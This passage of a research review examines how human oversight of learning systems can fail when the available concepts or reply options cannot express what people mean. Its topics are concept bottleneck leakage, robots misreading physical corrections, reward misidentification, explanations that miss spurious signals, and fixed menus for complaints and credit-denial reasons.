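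The cause is leakage, which means that information reaches the decision through the concept scores without being part of what the concepts mean. A score is usually a number, so it can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose scores of 0.6 and 0.9 for "square head" both count as yes, but 0.6 tends to occur when a robot has antennae. The final step can learn to use this difference to detect antennae. An overseer who confirms that the head is square replaces the score with a standard value for "yes", which removes the information about antennae.

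Skirzyński and colleagues checked this explanation by "correcting" each model with its own answers. If the model's score for a concept leaned towards yes, they entered yes. This keeps every concept's yes-or-no value and removes only the finer detail in the score. Among the robots they intervened on, the machine-labelled bottleneck lost 11.3 points of accuracy when they entered its own answers and 14.7 when they entered the true values. With the other two automated lists, the two losses were equal. With the full and incomplete lists, entering the bottleneck's own answers did not change accuracy on those robots, while entering the true values raised it by more than 25 points.

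The same pattern appeared with real images. For skin lesions, correcting every concept raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% when clinicians had supplied the concept labels. With automatic labels, accuracy fell from 69.7% to about 60% when the researchers corrected two concepts, and recovered to only 68.8% when they corrected all of them. In a test on 25 bird species, correcting every concept lowered the accuracy of the model with automatic labels from 84.8% to 44.5% and raised that of the other model from 39.6% to 70.6%, though these figures come from a single training run.

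Leakage can also make an explanation misleading when nobody corrects anything. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) covered the parts of a hummingbird photograph that showed certain concepts. The scores for several of those concepts rose instead of falling, and two of the four that the researchers displayed were now wrong. The model still named the species correctly. In this one example, a user would have seen a correct answer beside reasons that could not have led to it in the way they suggested.

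### The dispute over unnamed information

A strict bottleneck, whose final step uses only the concepts, loses a lot of accuracy when the concept list is short. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) tests this by cutting the bird list from 112 concepts to 22, keeping a random quarter of the concept groups. With the short list, a strict model identified 47.6% of birds correctly, while a model with the same 22 concepts and a side channel of 500 unnamed variables identified 73.3%. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that designers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete.

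The usual objection to side channels is that a model may learn to ignore its concepts. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) measured how often a model's decision stayed the same when they replaced the side channel's content with something unrelated to the image. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel. They did so even when adding two handwritten digits, a task for which the concepts were sufficient, and even in designs whose final step could have computed the sum from the concepts.

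Some designs need the side channel even when every relevant concept is on the list. If the final step is a weighted sum, it can't express "one or the other but not both", as in the example of the hospital robot's light and sound, so the side channel supplies that combination.

As a remedy, Debot and Marra penalise a model during training whenever its decisions with and without the side channel differ. Corrections then had more effect. In a model that judged whether a face looked young, the heaviest weights moved from unnamed variables to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. The penalty can reduce accuracy much more when the concepts are insufficient or the final step is too simple. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a cruder method, switching the whole side channel off at random during training so that the model learns to rely more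 on the concepts. In that design, correcting a concept does not change the side channel.

Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that side channels can block corrections, but attributes this to how the models are trained. With the full list of 112 bird concepts, every leaky model in the comparison became more accurate as the researcher corrected more concepts, though some improved much less than a strict model. With 22 concepts, several leaky models hardly responded to corrections. Adding one term to the training objective made them respond again. The term penalises wrong answers the model gives after every listed concept has been set to its true value.

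The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The unnamed variables must carry what the concepts leave out about the right answer, and what a concept contributes to the answer must sit in the part of the model that a correction changes. Write Y for the right answer, X for the image, C for the true concept values and R for the unnamed variables. The first condition is then

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

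where I(Y; R | C) is the information that R gives about Y to someone who already knows C. The extra training term promotes this directly. With all concepts correct, the lowest average loss that the final step can reach is the uncertainty about Y that remains given C and R, which equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). Training can't change H(Y | C), the uncertainty left by the concepts alone, so it can reduce the loss only by making R more informative.

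There is no such proof for the second condition. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that reading a concept from the place where corrections put it is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere. In one experiment that supports this, a network trained with the extra term but not directly on concept labels still learned to respond to corrections, and the units the corrections acted on partly corresponded to the right concepts.

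The paper also argues that the leaky model is no harder to interpret by the usual measures. The leaky model detected concepts about as well as the strict model. On average, 4.3 of its five heaviest weights for each species matched the strict model's, close to the 4.5 that two strict models shared. The paper adds that if the list of concepts is incomplete, a strict model can also only partly explain its predictions.

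That last step is less convincing. A strict model's concept values fully determine its decision, so they explain the decision completely even when it is wrong, though they can't explain the right answer. The leaky model's gain of 26 points means that, for at least a quarter of the birds, it is right where the strict model is wrong, presumably because it uses variables that no explanation mentions. An overseer who wants accurate answers may gladly accept this, but one who needs to know why the system acted has replaced errors caused by a missing concept with decisions that have an unnamed cause.

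The robot tests also suggest a limit to the defence. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, random corrections during training make leakage benign in concept embedding models. Skirzyński and colleagues trained their concept embedding model this way, but it still did no better than the ordinary network, because the missing concept mattered most for feet it hadn't seen. The bird tests don't raise this problem, since the same 200 species appear in training and testing. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage can severely weaken corrections when conditions change, but sets this aside as a general machine learning problem. It may be the main problem for overseers, because they are most likely to step in when a situation is unfamiliar.

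### Corrections that spread to unnamed variables

In most designs with a side channel, correcting a concept leaves the unnamed variables unchanged, even if they carry related information. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that updates the unnamed variables too. For each image, the network predicts an average score for every concept and every unnamed variable, along with a covariance matrix, which records how strongly the scores move together. It treats these scores as one joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. When an overseer sets some of the scores, the standard formula for a Gaussian gives the new averages for the rest.

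With one concept and one unnamed variable, the formula is

new average = old average + (covariance / variance of the concept) × (corrected score − predicted score).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives a concept a score of −1, which leans towards no, and an unnamed variable a score of 0.2. The concept's variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.5. The correction then goes through in four steps:

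1. The overseer says that the concept is present.
2. The model converts this "yes" into a high score typical of that concept in the training data, say 2. (It uses the 95th percentile of the predicted probabilities, and the 5th for "no".)
3. The concept's score has risen by 3, so the unnamed variable's average rises by 0.5 × 3, from 0.2 to 1.7. At the average score, its probability of being "on" goes from about 55% to 85%.
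4. The model draws on-or-off values for the unnamed variables from the updated distribution and computes the decision from them and the corrected concepts.

If the covariance were 0, the unnamed variable would not change. Marcou and colleagues also train the model with a version of Espinosa Zarlenga's extra term, so that the final step doesn't learn to ignore the concepts.

On the 22-concept bird list, the model with unnamed variables was right 68.2% of the time before any correction, compared with 49.0% for the same kind of model without them and 64.8% for an ordinary network. On a set of animal pictures with only 9 of the original 85 concepts, the figures were 91.8%, 68.4% and 92.5%, respectively. After full correction, the accuracy of the model with unnamed variables rose above 90% on the birds. A simple classifier given only the true values of all 22 concepts reaches 84.9%. The corrected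 model did better by combining the listed concepts with unnamed information. It also beat the concept embedding model when the researchers corrected only a few concepts, which is more likely in practice.

The training term seems to matter a lot. With 500 unnamed variables and no such term, correcting the concepts left accuracy almost unchanged. With the term, accuracy rose about as much as it did with 20 variables. The main experiments don't switch off the spreading itself, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from it. Marcou and colleagues also note that the covariance for a given image may be small, and then a correction barely reaches the unnamed variables.

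Spreading a correction also can't supply information that the overseer had no way to enter. The overseer would enter the same six answers, all "false", for the robot with flat L-shaped feet and the one with pointy three-sided feet. The model could distinguish the two only from the picture.

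## How does a learning system interpret a correction it has no concept for?

When a system learns from people, a correction changes its objective and so affects later decisions, whereas a concept intervention changes only one decision. If the system has no concept for what the person meant, it often takes the correction to be about a concept it does have, and acts on that interpretation until somebody corrects it again.

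Bobu and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that carries a coffee mug to a table. The mug is tilted, so a person takes hold of the arm and turns the mug upright. But the robot's objective has only one adjustable part, the weight on the mug's distance from the table. The usual learning rule compares the robot's planned path with the path that the push implies:

new weight = old weight − α × (distance after the push − distance before it),

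where α sets the size of the step and a higher weight makes the robot stay lower. The rule has no term for the mug's angle. If the person happens to lower the arm while turning the mug, the weight rises and the robot moves closer to the table. If the next push happens to lift the arm, the weight falls again. In the example, the robot learned weights that nobody had asked for, and its path wavered up and down.

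The group had described the problem two years earlier in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018). In that paper, a person pushes the robot's arm away from her body, and the robot learns to stay closer to the table.

### Estimating whether any objective fits

To learn from a push or a demonstration, the robot needs a model of how people choose their inputs. Bobu and colleagues use a common one:

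P(input, given an objective and β) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the input under that objective).

People are more likely to choose inputs with a low cost, and the number β sets how strongly they favour them. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the lowest-cost input. Designers usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate it together with the objective, and call the estimate situational confidence. If the person's input looks inefficient under every objective the robot can consider, the best estimate of β is low for each one, which suggests that none is right.

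In this invented example, a person guides a cup along one of three paths, and the robot considers two objectives: staying close to the table and staying away from the laptop.

| Path | Cost if the person cares about the table | Cost if the person cares about the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Low, over the laptop | 0 | 6 |
| High, round the laptop | 6 | 0 |
| Fairly low, over the laptop, round the person's chair | 4 | 6 |

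The person takes the path round the chair because they don't want coffee on their clothes. With β fixed at 1, the probability of that path is

exp(−4) / (exp(0) + exp(−6) + exp(−4)) ≈ 0.018

if they care about the table, and about 0.0025 if they care about the laptop. Both numbers are tiny, but one is seven times the other. A robot that began undecided is now 88% sure that the person cares about the table.

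If the robot also considers β = 0, each path has a probability of 1/3 under either objective. If all four combinations of objective and β start equally likely, the robot ends up 97% sure that β is 0, because the path the person took is far more likely if they chose at random than if they were pursuing either objective. It puts the chance that the person cares about the table at 51%, so it has learned almost nothing about their objective. If the person had taken the low path instead, that chance would have risen to 80%.

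The real system compared 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β. This was too slow for corrections made while the arm was moving, so Bobu and colleagues used a short cut based on effort:

β ≈ k / (2λ × (effort of the push − least effort that would have had the same effect)).

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, λ sets how heavily effort counts, effort is the squared size of the push, and "effect" covers only the concepts the robot knows. If someone who wants the mug lower pushes it straight down, little effort is wasted and β is high. If they also turn the mug upright on the way down, they use much more effort than lowering it required, so β is low. The robot converts β into a probability that one of its concepts accounts for the push, and the lower that probability is, the less it changes its weights.

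At the extreme, the robot learns nothing from the push and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. It avoids learning the wrong lesson, but the person's objection has no lasting effect. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with someone could stop and ask for clarification instead.

### Three studies with people

In the first study, 12 people guided a robot arm holding a cup from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, across a laptop. The robot could consider efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right objective with high confidence. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which none of the robot's objectives covered, its estimates of β were low throughout.

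Another 12 people corrected the robot by pushing its moving arm to change its distance from the table, its distance from themselves or the angle of the cup. The robot recorded the pushes without learning from them. The researchers then analysed the recordings several times, changing which concepts the robot had, so the same push could have a matching concept in one analysis and none in another. Estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot had the matching concept (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). The 521 degrees of freedom presumably reflect repeated analyses of the same pushes, since only 12 people took part. Pushes without a matching concept still noticeably changed the concepts the robot did have, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned something false.

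The third study tested the cautious learner while people were using it. Twelve participants, ten of them with technical backgrounds, corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant concept in two of the four tasks. Each participant used both the cautious learner and one that kept β fixed, without knowing how either worked. Showing participants the path they should teach let the researchers measure how far the robot ended up from it.

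When the concept was missing, the cautious robot ended up closer to the target (p = 0.001). When the concept was present, the two learners did equally well (p = 0.9991), so caution apparently did not hurt performance. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious robot, including less need to undo their own corrections (p = 0.0046). But the cautious robot still had no way to learn the real preference, even though it avoided learning a false one, and participants did not rate it significantly better at doing the task as they wanted (p = 0.348) or at understanding how they wanted it done (p = 0.46).

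### When the wrong concept fits

Bobu and colleagues also report a case where the method fails. They again asked the 12 demonstrators to keep the cup away from their bodies, but changed where the person was. All the paths avoided the person, and some also stayed far from the laptop. The robot inferred with high confidence from one of these paths that the person wanted it to avoid the laptop.

This lesson would hold only while the laptop and the person stayed in place. If someone moved the laptop to the far side of the table, the robot might carry coffee straight past the person to avoid the laptop. Its confidence score, β, would not reveal the problem, because β measures how well an objective predicts people's actions, and an objective can predict those actions well without being the reason for them.

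In the invented example, suppose the person takes the high path round the laptop because it also keeps the cup away from their chair. After one demonstration, the robot assigns a 60% probability to "cares about the laptop, β = 1". After three identical demonstrations, it assigns 93%, so repeating the same evidence only makes it more confident in the wrong explanation.

Varied demonstrations can expose the mistake. Some demonstrators took the shortest path that avoided their bodies and ignored the laptop, and the robot had low confidence in those demonstrations. When the researchers pooled all 12, confidence stayed low, although slightly higher for the laptop than for the other objectives. At home, one person who always sits in the same chair may never give a demonstration that reveals the mistake.

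Giving the robot more concepts helps if the missing one is among them. If it isn't, the extra concepts add more ways to fit the input by accident. Suppose the robot in the example of the person who took the path round the chair has a third objective, "stay close to the window", and that path happens to run past the window. The path then has a penalty of 0 under the new objective, while the other two paths have a penalty of 6. With two objectives, the robot assigned a 97% probability to neither fitting. With three, the probability that none fits falls to 50%, and after three such demonstrations the robot assigns a 93% probability to the person caring about the window.

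Bobu and colleagues describe a fundamental problem with expressive hypothesis spaces. Each input may fit some objective, and only a large and varied set of inputs will show that no single objective fits them all. A larger vocabulary should therefore have fewer gaps, but those that remain will be harder to notice.

The score can also be low when no objective is missing. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance along the whole path, so the ideal demonstration lowered the cup to the table at once and slid it along. Most people lowered it gradually, so single demonstrations scored low, although the robot found the right objective from all 12 together. The method can't distinguish a missing objective from a wrong model of how people behave.

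### Comparisons can go wrong in the same way

Christiano and colleagues' method lets people compare behaviors without naming anything, but the reward function learned from those comparisons can use only the information it receives. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when some of that information is missing. They simulated a robot that feeds a patient with a spoon and used a program instead of a person to choose between pairs of runs.

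When the learned reward function received everything the preferences depended on, the trained robot succeeded in 97.3% of attempts. When the researchers hid the food from the reward function, the success rate fell to 4.0%, and the robot brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of attempts without observing the food, so the hidden information was needed to learn the preferences but not to act on them. Without that information, the reward function put too much weight on the spoon's distance from the mouth. It also put some weight on a joint angle and two components of the robot's action, which were unrelated to the preferences.

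Neither adding inputs nor using larger networks reliably helped. In a task where an arm reaches for a target, performance fell almost steadily as the researchers added irrelevant features. The usual check, which tests the learned reward function on comparisons it hasn't seen, can also fail to reveal the problem. In one version of the reaching task, the function agreed with 96.6% of these comparisons, but a robot trained on it reached the target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a robot trained on the true reward.

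One of their results suggests that an explicit concept can help even when the raw information is available. A reward function for scratching an itch had all the measurements it needed but failed, even with more data and a larger network. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one feature for whether the robot had successfully scratched.

### Wrong assumptions about what the person could have done

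A system can also misread people because it is wrong about their options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes they saw both packs will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

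The harm depends on which options the robot gets wrong. Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across grids with patches of lava, and compared robots that were wrong about the person's options with one that knew them. Regret is the reward a robot loses by being wrong, so negative regret means the mistake happened to help.

| Class | Was the best option open to the person? | Options the robot assumed | Average regret |
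|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Only some of the real ones | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | All the real ones and some others | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Some of the real ones and some others | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | All the real ones and some others | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Some of the real ones and some others | 2.059 |

Each class had 24 cases, and the median regret was 0 in every class, so most mistakes did not matter. A1 and A2 cancel exactly because swapping the robot's assumed options with the person's real options turns an A1 case into an A2 case and reverses the sign of the regret. The average is zero as long as both arrangements are equally likely and the person would choose the same route in either.

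B3 is much worse, with a highest regret of 24.7. In one example, the person can choose only between two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of the person's options omits the other bad route and includes shorter routes with less lava that the person could not take. The person's choice is the worst on that list, so the robot infers that the person likes long routes through lava.

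Overseers with a fixed vocabulary are in a similar position, because they may be unable to give the reply they most want to give. The ladder user who asked the agent to avoid has_broken_ladder had four concepts to choose from, and the storage area was not one of them. A system that assumes the user could have named it will conclude that they had no objection to it, just as it might read silence as indifference. Designers should be able to prevent this mistake, since they know which replies the interface offers.

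Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few when in doubt, which makes B3 less likely. This still causes harm when the best reply is unavailable, but it is the milder harm of B2. The choice sets were mostly random and the worlds tiny, so the order of the classes is more informative than the size of the numbers.

### Concepts that the demonstrations didn't cover

A robot can have the right concept and still learn to give it the wrong weight. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and carry it past a laptop at whatever distance is convenient. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care how close the cup gets to the laptop or was concentrating on keeping it upright.

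*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this by giving each concept its own β. If the β for laptop distance is 0, every weight on that distance predicts the demonstrations equally well, so the demonstrations contain no evidence about the weight. The method looks for such concepts by measuring how much each one varies across demonstrations. People tend to keep a quantity steady when they are attending to it, so wide variation suggests they weren't attending to it. The robot compares the variation with simulations in which it knows which concepts mattered. It then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.

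In a test of these requests with a real robot arm, 12 participants gave new demonstrations after no guidance, after watching the robot carry out what it had learned, or after hearing which concept the robot was uncertain about. The learned reward function improved only when the robot named the concept, by 0.021 on a normalised scale, and got slightly worse in the other two cases (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001). People who watched the robot often misidentified what it had failed to learn.

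Much of the benefit came from how the robot used the new demonstrations. Once it had named a concept, it could assume that people were attending to that concept and weight their demonstrations accordingly. Without that weighting, the reward function got worse even in the naming condition. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. The researchers had also arranged for the robot to always name the right concept.

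This method complements situational confidence but can't replace it, because it measures variation only in the concepts on its list. If distance from the person's body weren't on the list, people would never be asked about it. In some of the simulations, a language model also removed concepts that a typical person would consider irrelevant to the task. This saves people from pointless questions, but it could also remove a concept that matters to someone who isn't typical.

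### Similar mistakes in larger models

Language models can learn far more patterns than a robot with three features, so the accidental fits that Bobu and colleagues warned about should be common. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found the source of one in Tülu 3, an open language model whose developers released all its training data. The developers wanted it to contradict false assumptions. About 250 of their training examples were questions about when somebody invented something they hadn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, paired with answers that rejected the claim. Tülu 3 also learned to reject true claims in the same format, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

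The model probably had the concept of a false claim. In the examples, falsehood and the form of the question occurred together, as the laptop and the person's body did for the robot, and the model learned to respond to the form. To confirm the cause, Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of these examples. Removing them reduced the mistake, and so did adding correctly answered questions about true inventions. All the models still rejected more than 90% of false claims, so a developer who tested only the intended behaviour would have thought the training had succeeded.

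Commercial models from late 2025 made similar mistakes. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and gave the correct answer as 5 + 8 = 13. The researchers built a tool that searches for prompts likely to cause a chosen fault. Between 9% and 52% of the prompts it found for unwarranted contradiction produced that fault, depending on the commercial model. Because the tool searched for such prompts deliberately, these percentages don't measure how often the fault occurs in everyday use.

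In a looser parallel, *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports that language models trained on material marked "do not use" learned to produce that material. The paper attributes this to the models learning what tends to follow a given context, but not why it is there.

Systems that turn corrections into explicit rules can also apply those rules too widely. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that writes small programs from corrections and reuses them. The researchers simulated corrections to 299 questions and tested the system on 1,201 others. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and completeness, rose from 77.9% to 84.9% on values it had to derive. But the overall average obscures a drop from 100% to 5.9% on 17 questions about anti-VEGF drugs, which block the growth of blood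 vessels. On those questions, the system reused a rule from a neighbouring group of questions.

For large robot models, one remedy is to have people give a reason with each correction. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) point out in *OopsieRecover* that a movement alone doesn't show which property mattered. In their system, a person takes over the robot and explains why, for instance that the mug should stay upright. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, proposes a rule for when the correction applies and what to penalise. The system then tests the rule against all the recorded corrections of the same kind. With five to eight corrections per task, the robot's average progress on real tasks was 61.0%, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method.

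A rule that fits all of those corrections by accident could still pass this test. The rule "Avoid the laptop" would have passed if every demonstrator had taken the wide path. The rules also have their own vocabulary of geometric relations between objects, so if someone stops the robot because a pan is too hot, the nearest available rule may be one about distance from the pan.

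## Do people voice objections that the explanation has no words for?

A person who pushes a robot's arm has already noticed a problem and decided to act on it, but someone who reads an explanation may not notice the problem, or may notice it and not act. Suppose the robot that carries paint explains its path as "short, slow, level", above a form where people can mark any of those three as a problem. The path passes over somebody's head. One reader finds the reasons sensible and never thinks about who is underneath. Another sees the danger, finds no box for it and closes the form. A third also sees the danger and ticks "short", because the robot should have taken a longer route around the person.

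The designer's records now show two satisfied people and one who dislikes short paths. If the designer makes the robot take longer routes in response, some of those routes may pass over people too. A better form might have helped the reader who gave up and the one who ticked "short", but not the reader who never noticed.

### When the explanation leaves the problem out

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people find a flaw that nobody has told them about. The flaws were spurious signals, features of the training images that predict the right answer but have no real connection with it. In one task, a model estimated a child's stage of development from an x-ray of the hand. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children at the stage before puberty,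 and the model learned to rely on the tag.

One of the methods they tested, TCAV, explains a model through concepts that people choose. Someone collects example images of a concept, and a simple classifier finds the direction in the network's internal data that corresponds to it. The method then measures how much the score for an answer changes along that direction. For the x-rays, the researchers used six parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist. On those six concepts, a statistical test could not distinguish the model that relied on the tag from a sound one. When they added the tag as a seventh concept, the reliance showed up. An overseer with the original list would have seen an ordinary medical explanation and had no reason to object. (A blurred background was hard to detect even when it was on the list.)

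They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge models that identify dog breeds. They told one of two groups that the models might rely on spurious signals. People saw the predictions either alone or with one type of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

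| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the flawed model. Without the warning, each type of explanation still lowered the flawed model's median rating from 4 to 3, and the differences were statistically significant. Saliency maps and concept scores did this without lowering the median for the sound model. Some people apparently sensed that something was wrong, so Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that none of the methods was effective without the warning seems slightly too strong. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a developer can't tell from a vague doubt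 what to fix.

Knowing what to look for can also lead to false alarms. The saliency methods often highlighted the hospital tag even for a model that ignored it, so someone who suspected the tag could easily have concluded that the model was using it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious signals. But it bases this on a comparison of explanations from flawed and sound models, and readers can overlook a clue that an explanation contains. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) found no evidence that saliency maps helped people familiar with machine learning choose between models. It had too few participants to detect small improvements, and it did not test spurious signals.

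A more recent experiment suggests that a longer explanation can make people less likely to object. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and that everyone else will pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than a model that predicts a pass for everyone (94.8%). The 83 participants each saw eight candidates' profiles with the model's predictions. One group saw little else, a second also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. All the added information was true, but none of it revealed which features the model used.

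People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. Of the 28 people with the shortest explanation, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender and 8 said important information was missing. Both kinds of comment were rarer in the other groups. One participant wrote that the model was fair "in that it has no racial or gender bias".

Participants could see the candidates' race and gender and write whatever they liked about the model's fairness, but nobody fully identified the cause and only three people identified part of it. Their task was arguably easier than spotting something absent from the vocabulary altogether. But the researchers had chosen the extra information to mislead, which most designers don't do.

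People can notice unlisted problems when asked to look for mistakes. In *Clarify* (2024), 26 non-experts described the errors of image classifiers in their own words. They found that models trained on celebrity photographs consistently misclassified people with "dirty blonde" and "bleach blond" hair, which nobody had previously identified. But this works only if the problem produces visible mistakes. For example, an x-ray model that relies on a hospital tag gives correct answers as long as the tag predicts the diagnosis.

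### Menus of complaints

Social media companies have long collected objections through menus, where a user reporting a post typically chooses a heading such as spam or harassment. Crawford and Gillespie (2016), in *What is a flag for?*, describe such tools as a vocabulary of complaint. From a flag, the company learns that somebody objected, but very little about why. They also note that people use flags strategically, so a count of flags under a heading is a poor measure of how many people sincerely hold that objection. If a complaint has no heading of its own, the company may find it under another one or not at all.

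Under US credit rules, the menu limits the explanation instead. Lenders must give specific reasons when they turn someone down. *Appendix C to Part 1002*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's regulation on equal credit opportunity, contains a sample form with 23 reasons to tick, including "length of employment" and "bankruptcy", and a line for "Other, specify". An applicant who wants to object has to respond to whatever the lender ticked.

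CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) gives the example of a lender whose complex algorithm rejects someone because of their profession. It says the lender would probably break the law by giving the reason as "insufficient projected income", even if it believed that profession was a guide to future earnings. An applicant given that reason might well send in payslips, and the lender would never learn that they objected to being judged by their profession. According to the circular, a lender may not tick the closest reason on a sample form if that reason is inaccurate. It must change the form or tick "other" and explain. One sample form does list "type of occupation" as a reason.

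The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with many other guidance documents, and its website now marks it as archived. The Federal Register notice (2025) describes the withdrawals as "not necessarily final" and gives general reasons for them. The CFPB wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces compliance burdens, it is cutting back enforcement, and it doesn't think lenders' reliance on the guidance justifies keeping it.

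The ban on ticking the nearest reason still applies to lenders because it comes from the regulation's official comments, which the circular only quoted. The comment still appeared on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal regulations, when it last checked for updates on 24 August 2026. The Bureau amended the regulation in 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns the reasons for a denial. Lenders have, however, lost the Bureau's guidance on applying the ban to algorithms.

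Even an accurate reason may give an applicant little basis for disputing the decision. The same comment allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant's residence was too short or why its length mattered.

Colorado will require more from 1 January 2027, when banks there must show people all the data an AI system used to deny them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct inaccuracies, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This resembles a concept intervention, since the applicant can replace a wrong value with the right one. But it doesn't by itself help someone whose profession is recorded correctly and who thinks the bank shouldn't consider it.

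### When a system learns from what people leave out

Some methods treat an unmentioned feature as evidence that the person doesn't care about it. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask people to choose between two options, compare them feature by feature, and describe which features mattered. If someone says they picked a mushroom for its colour and shape, the method infers that weight was irrelevant to that choice.

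The learned reward of an option is a weighted sum of rewards for its features. Training minimises

loss = (1 − s) × comparison loss + s × feature loss,

where s is between 0 and 1. The comparison loss is −log P(chosen option preferred), using the same formula for P as Christiano and colleagues' method for comparing clips. The feature loss applies that formula to each feature separately, for example to the learned rewards for two mushrooms' colours. Peng and colleagues found that s = 0.5 consistently worked best.

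The method then creates extra comparisons by swapping the values of unmentioned features between the two options and keeping the person's choice. Suppose someone prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) because of the first feature, which might be the amount of poison. The method adds a comparison in which (0, 2) is preferred to (10, 1). With four unmentioned features, one answer can produce up to 15 extra comparisons.

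In simulations with mushrooms that varied in six features, this method learned a more accurate reward function from fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning did. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. A study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, gave similar results. People who described the important features did not take significantly longer than people who only chose between mushrooms (p = 0.41), but those who had to compare every feature without describing what mattered did (p = 0.03).

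The inference is reasonable if people can mention everything that matters to them. The researchers ensured this by telling participants which features to care about. When someone cannot mention a feature, the same inference can erase an objection they successfully made.

Suppose the paint robot's data record whether a path passes over a person, but the form lists only "short", "slow" and "level" as reasons. Someone faces the earlier choice between path P, over empty floor, and path Q, over a person, and picks P. When asked what mattered, they tick "level" because it is the nearest available reason.

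The method now treats "short", "slow" and "over a person" as irrelevant. Three features can be swapped in seven ways, which makes eight comparisons with the original. Swapping "short" or "slow" changes nothing, because the paths match on both. Swapping "over a person" reverses the comparison, so that the path over a person beats the one over empty floor. Exactly four of the eight comparisons include that swap. If w is the reward for passing over a person, the total comparison loss is

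4 × log(1 + exp(w)) + 4 × log(1 + exp(−w)),

which is lowest at w = 0. The feature loss can't change this, because nobody asked the person to compare the paths on that feature. The robot learns that it makes no difference whether somebody is under the paint. The original comparison alone would have made w negative, so the robot would have learned the right lesson if it had never asked for a reason.

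The remedy is to swap only features that the form let people mention. All the comparisons would then favour P, and w would be negative. If the robot's data did not record people under the path, there would be nothing to swap, and the danger would be the same as for robots that misread physical corrections.

Letting people type their reasons doesn't avoid the problem if the system then sorts those reasons into a fixed list. Peng and colleagues also tested their method on written descriptions of flight preferences, which GPT-4 converted into yes-or-no answers about eight features, such as price and the number of stops. None of the eight would have covered a traveller's request for more legroom, and when making its swaps, the method would have treated any feature the traveller hadn't mentioned as irrelevant.

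### "Other" boxes and plain rejection

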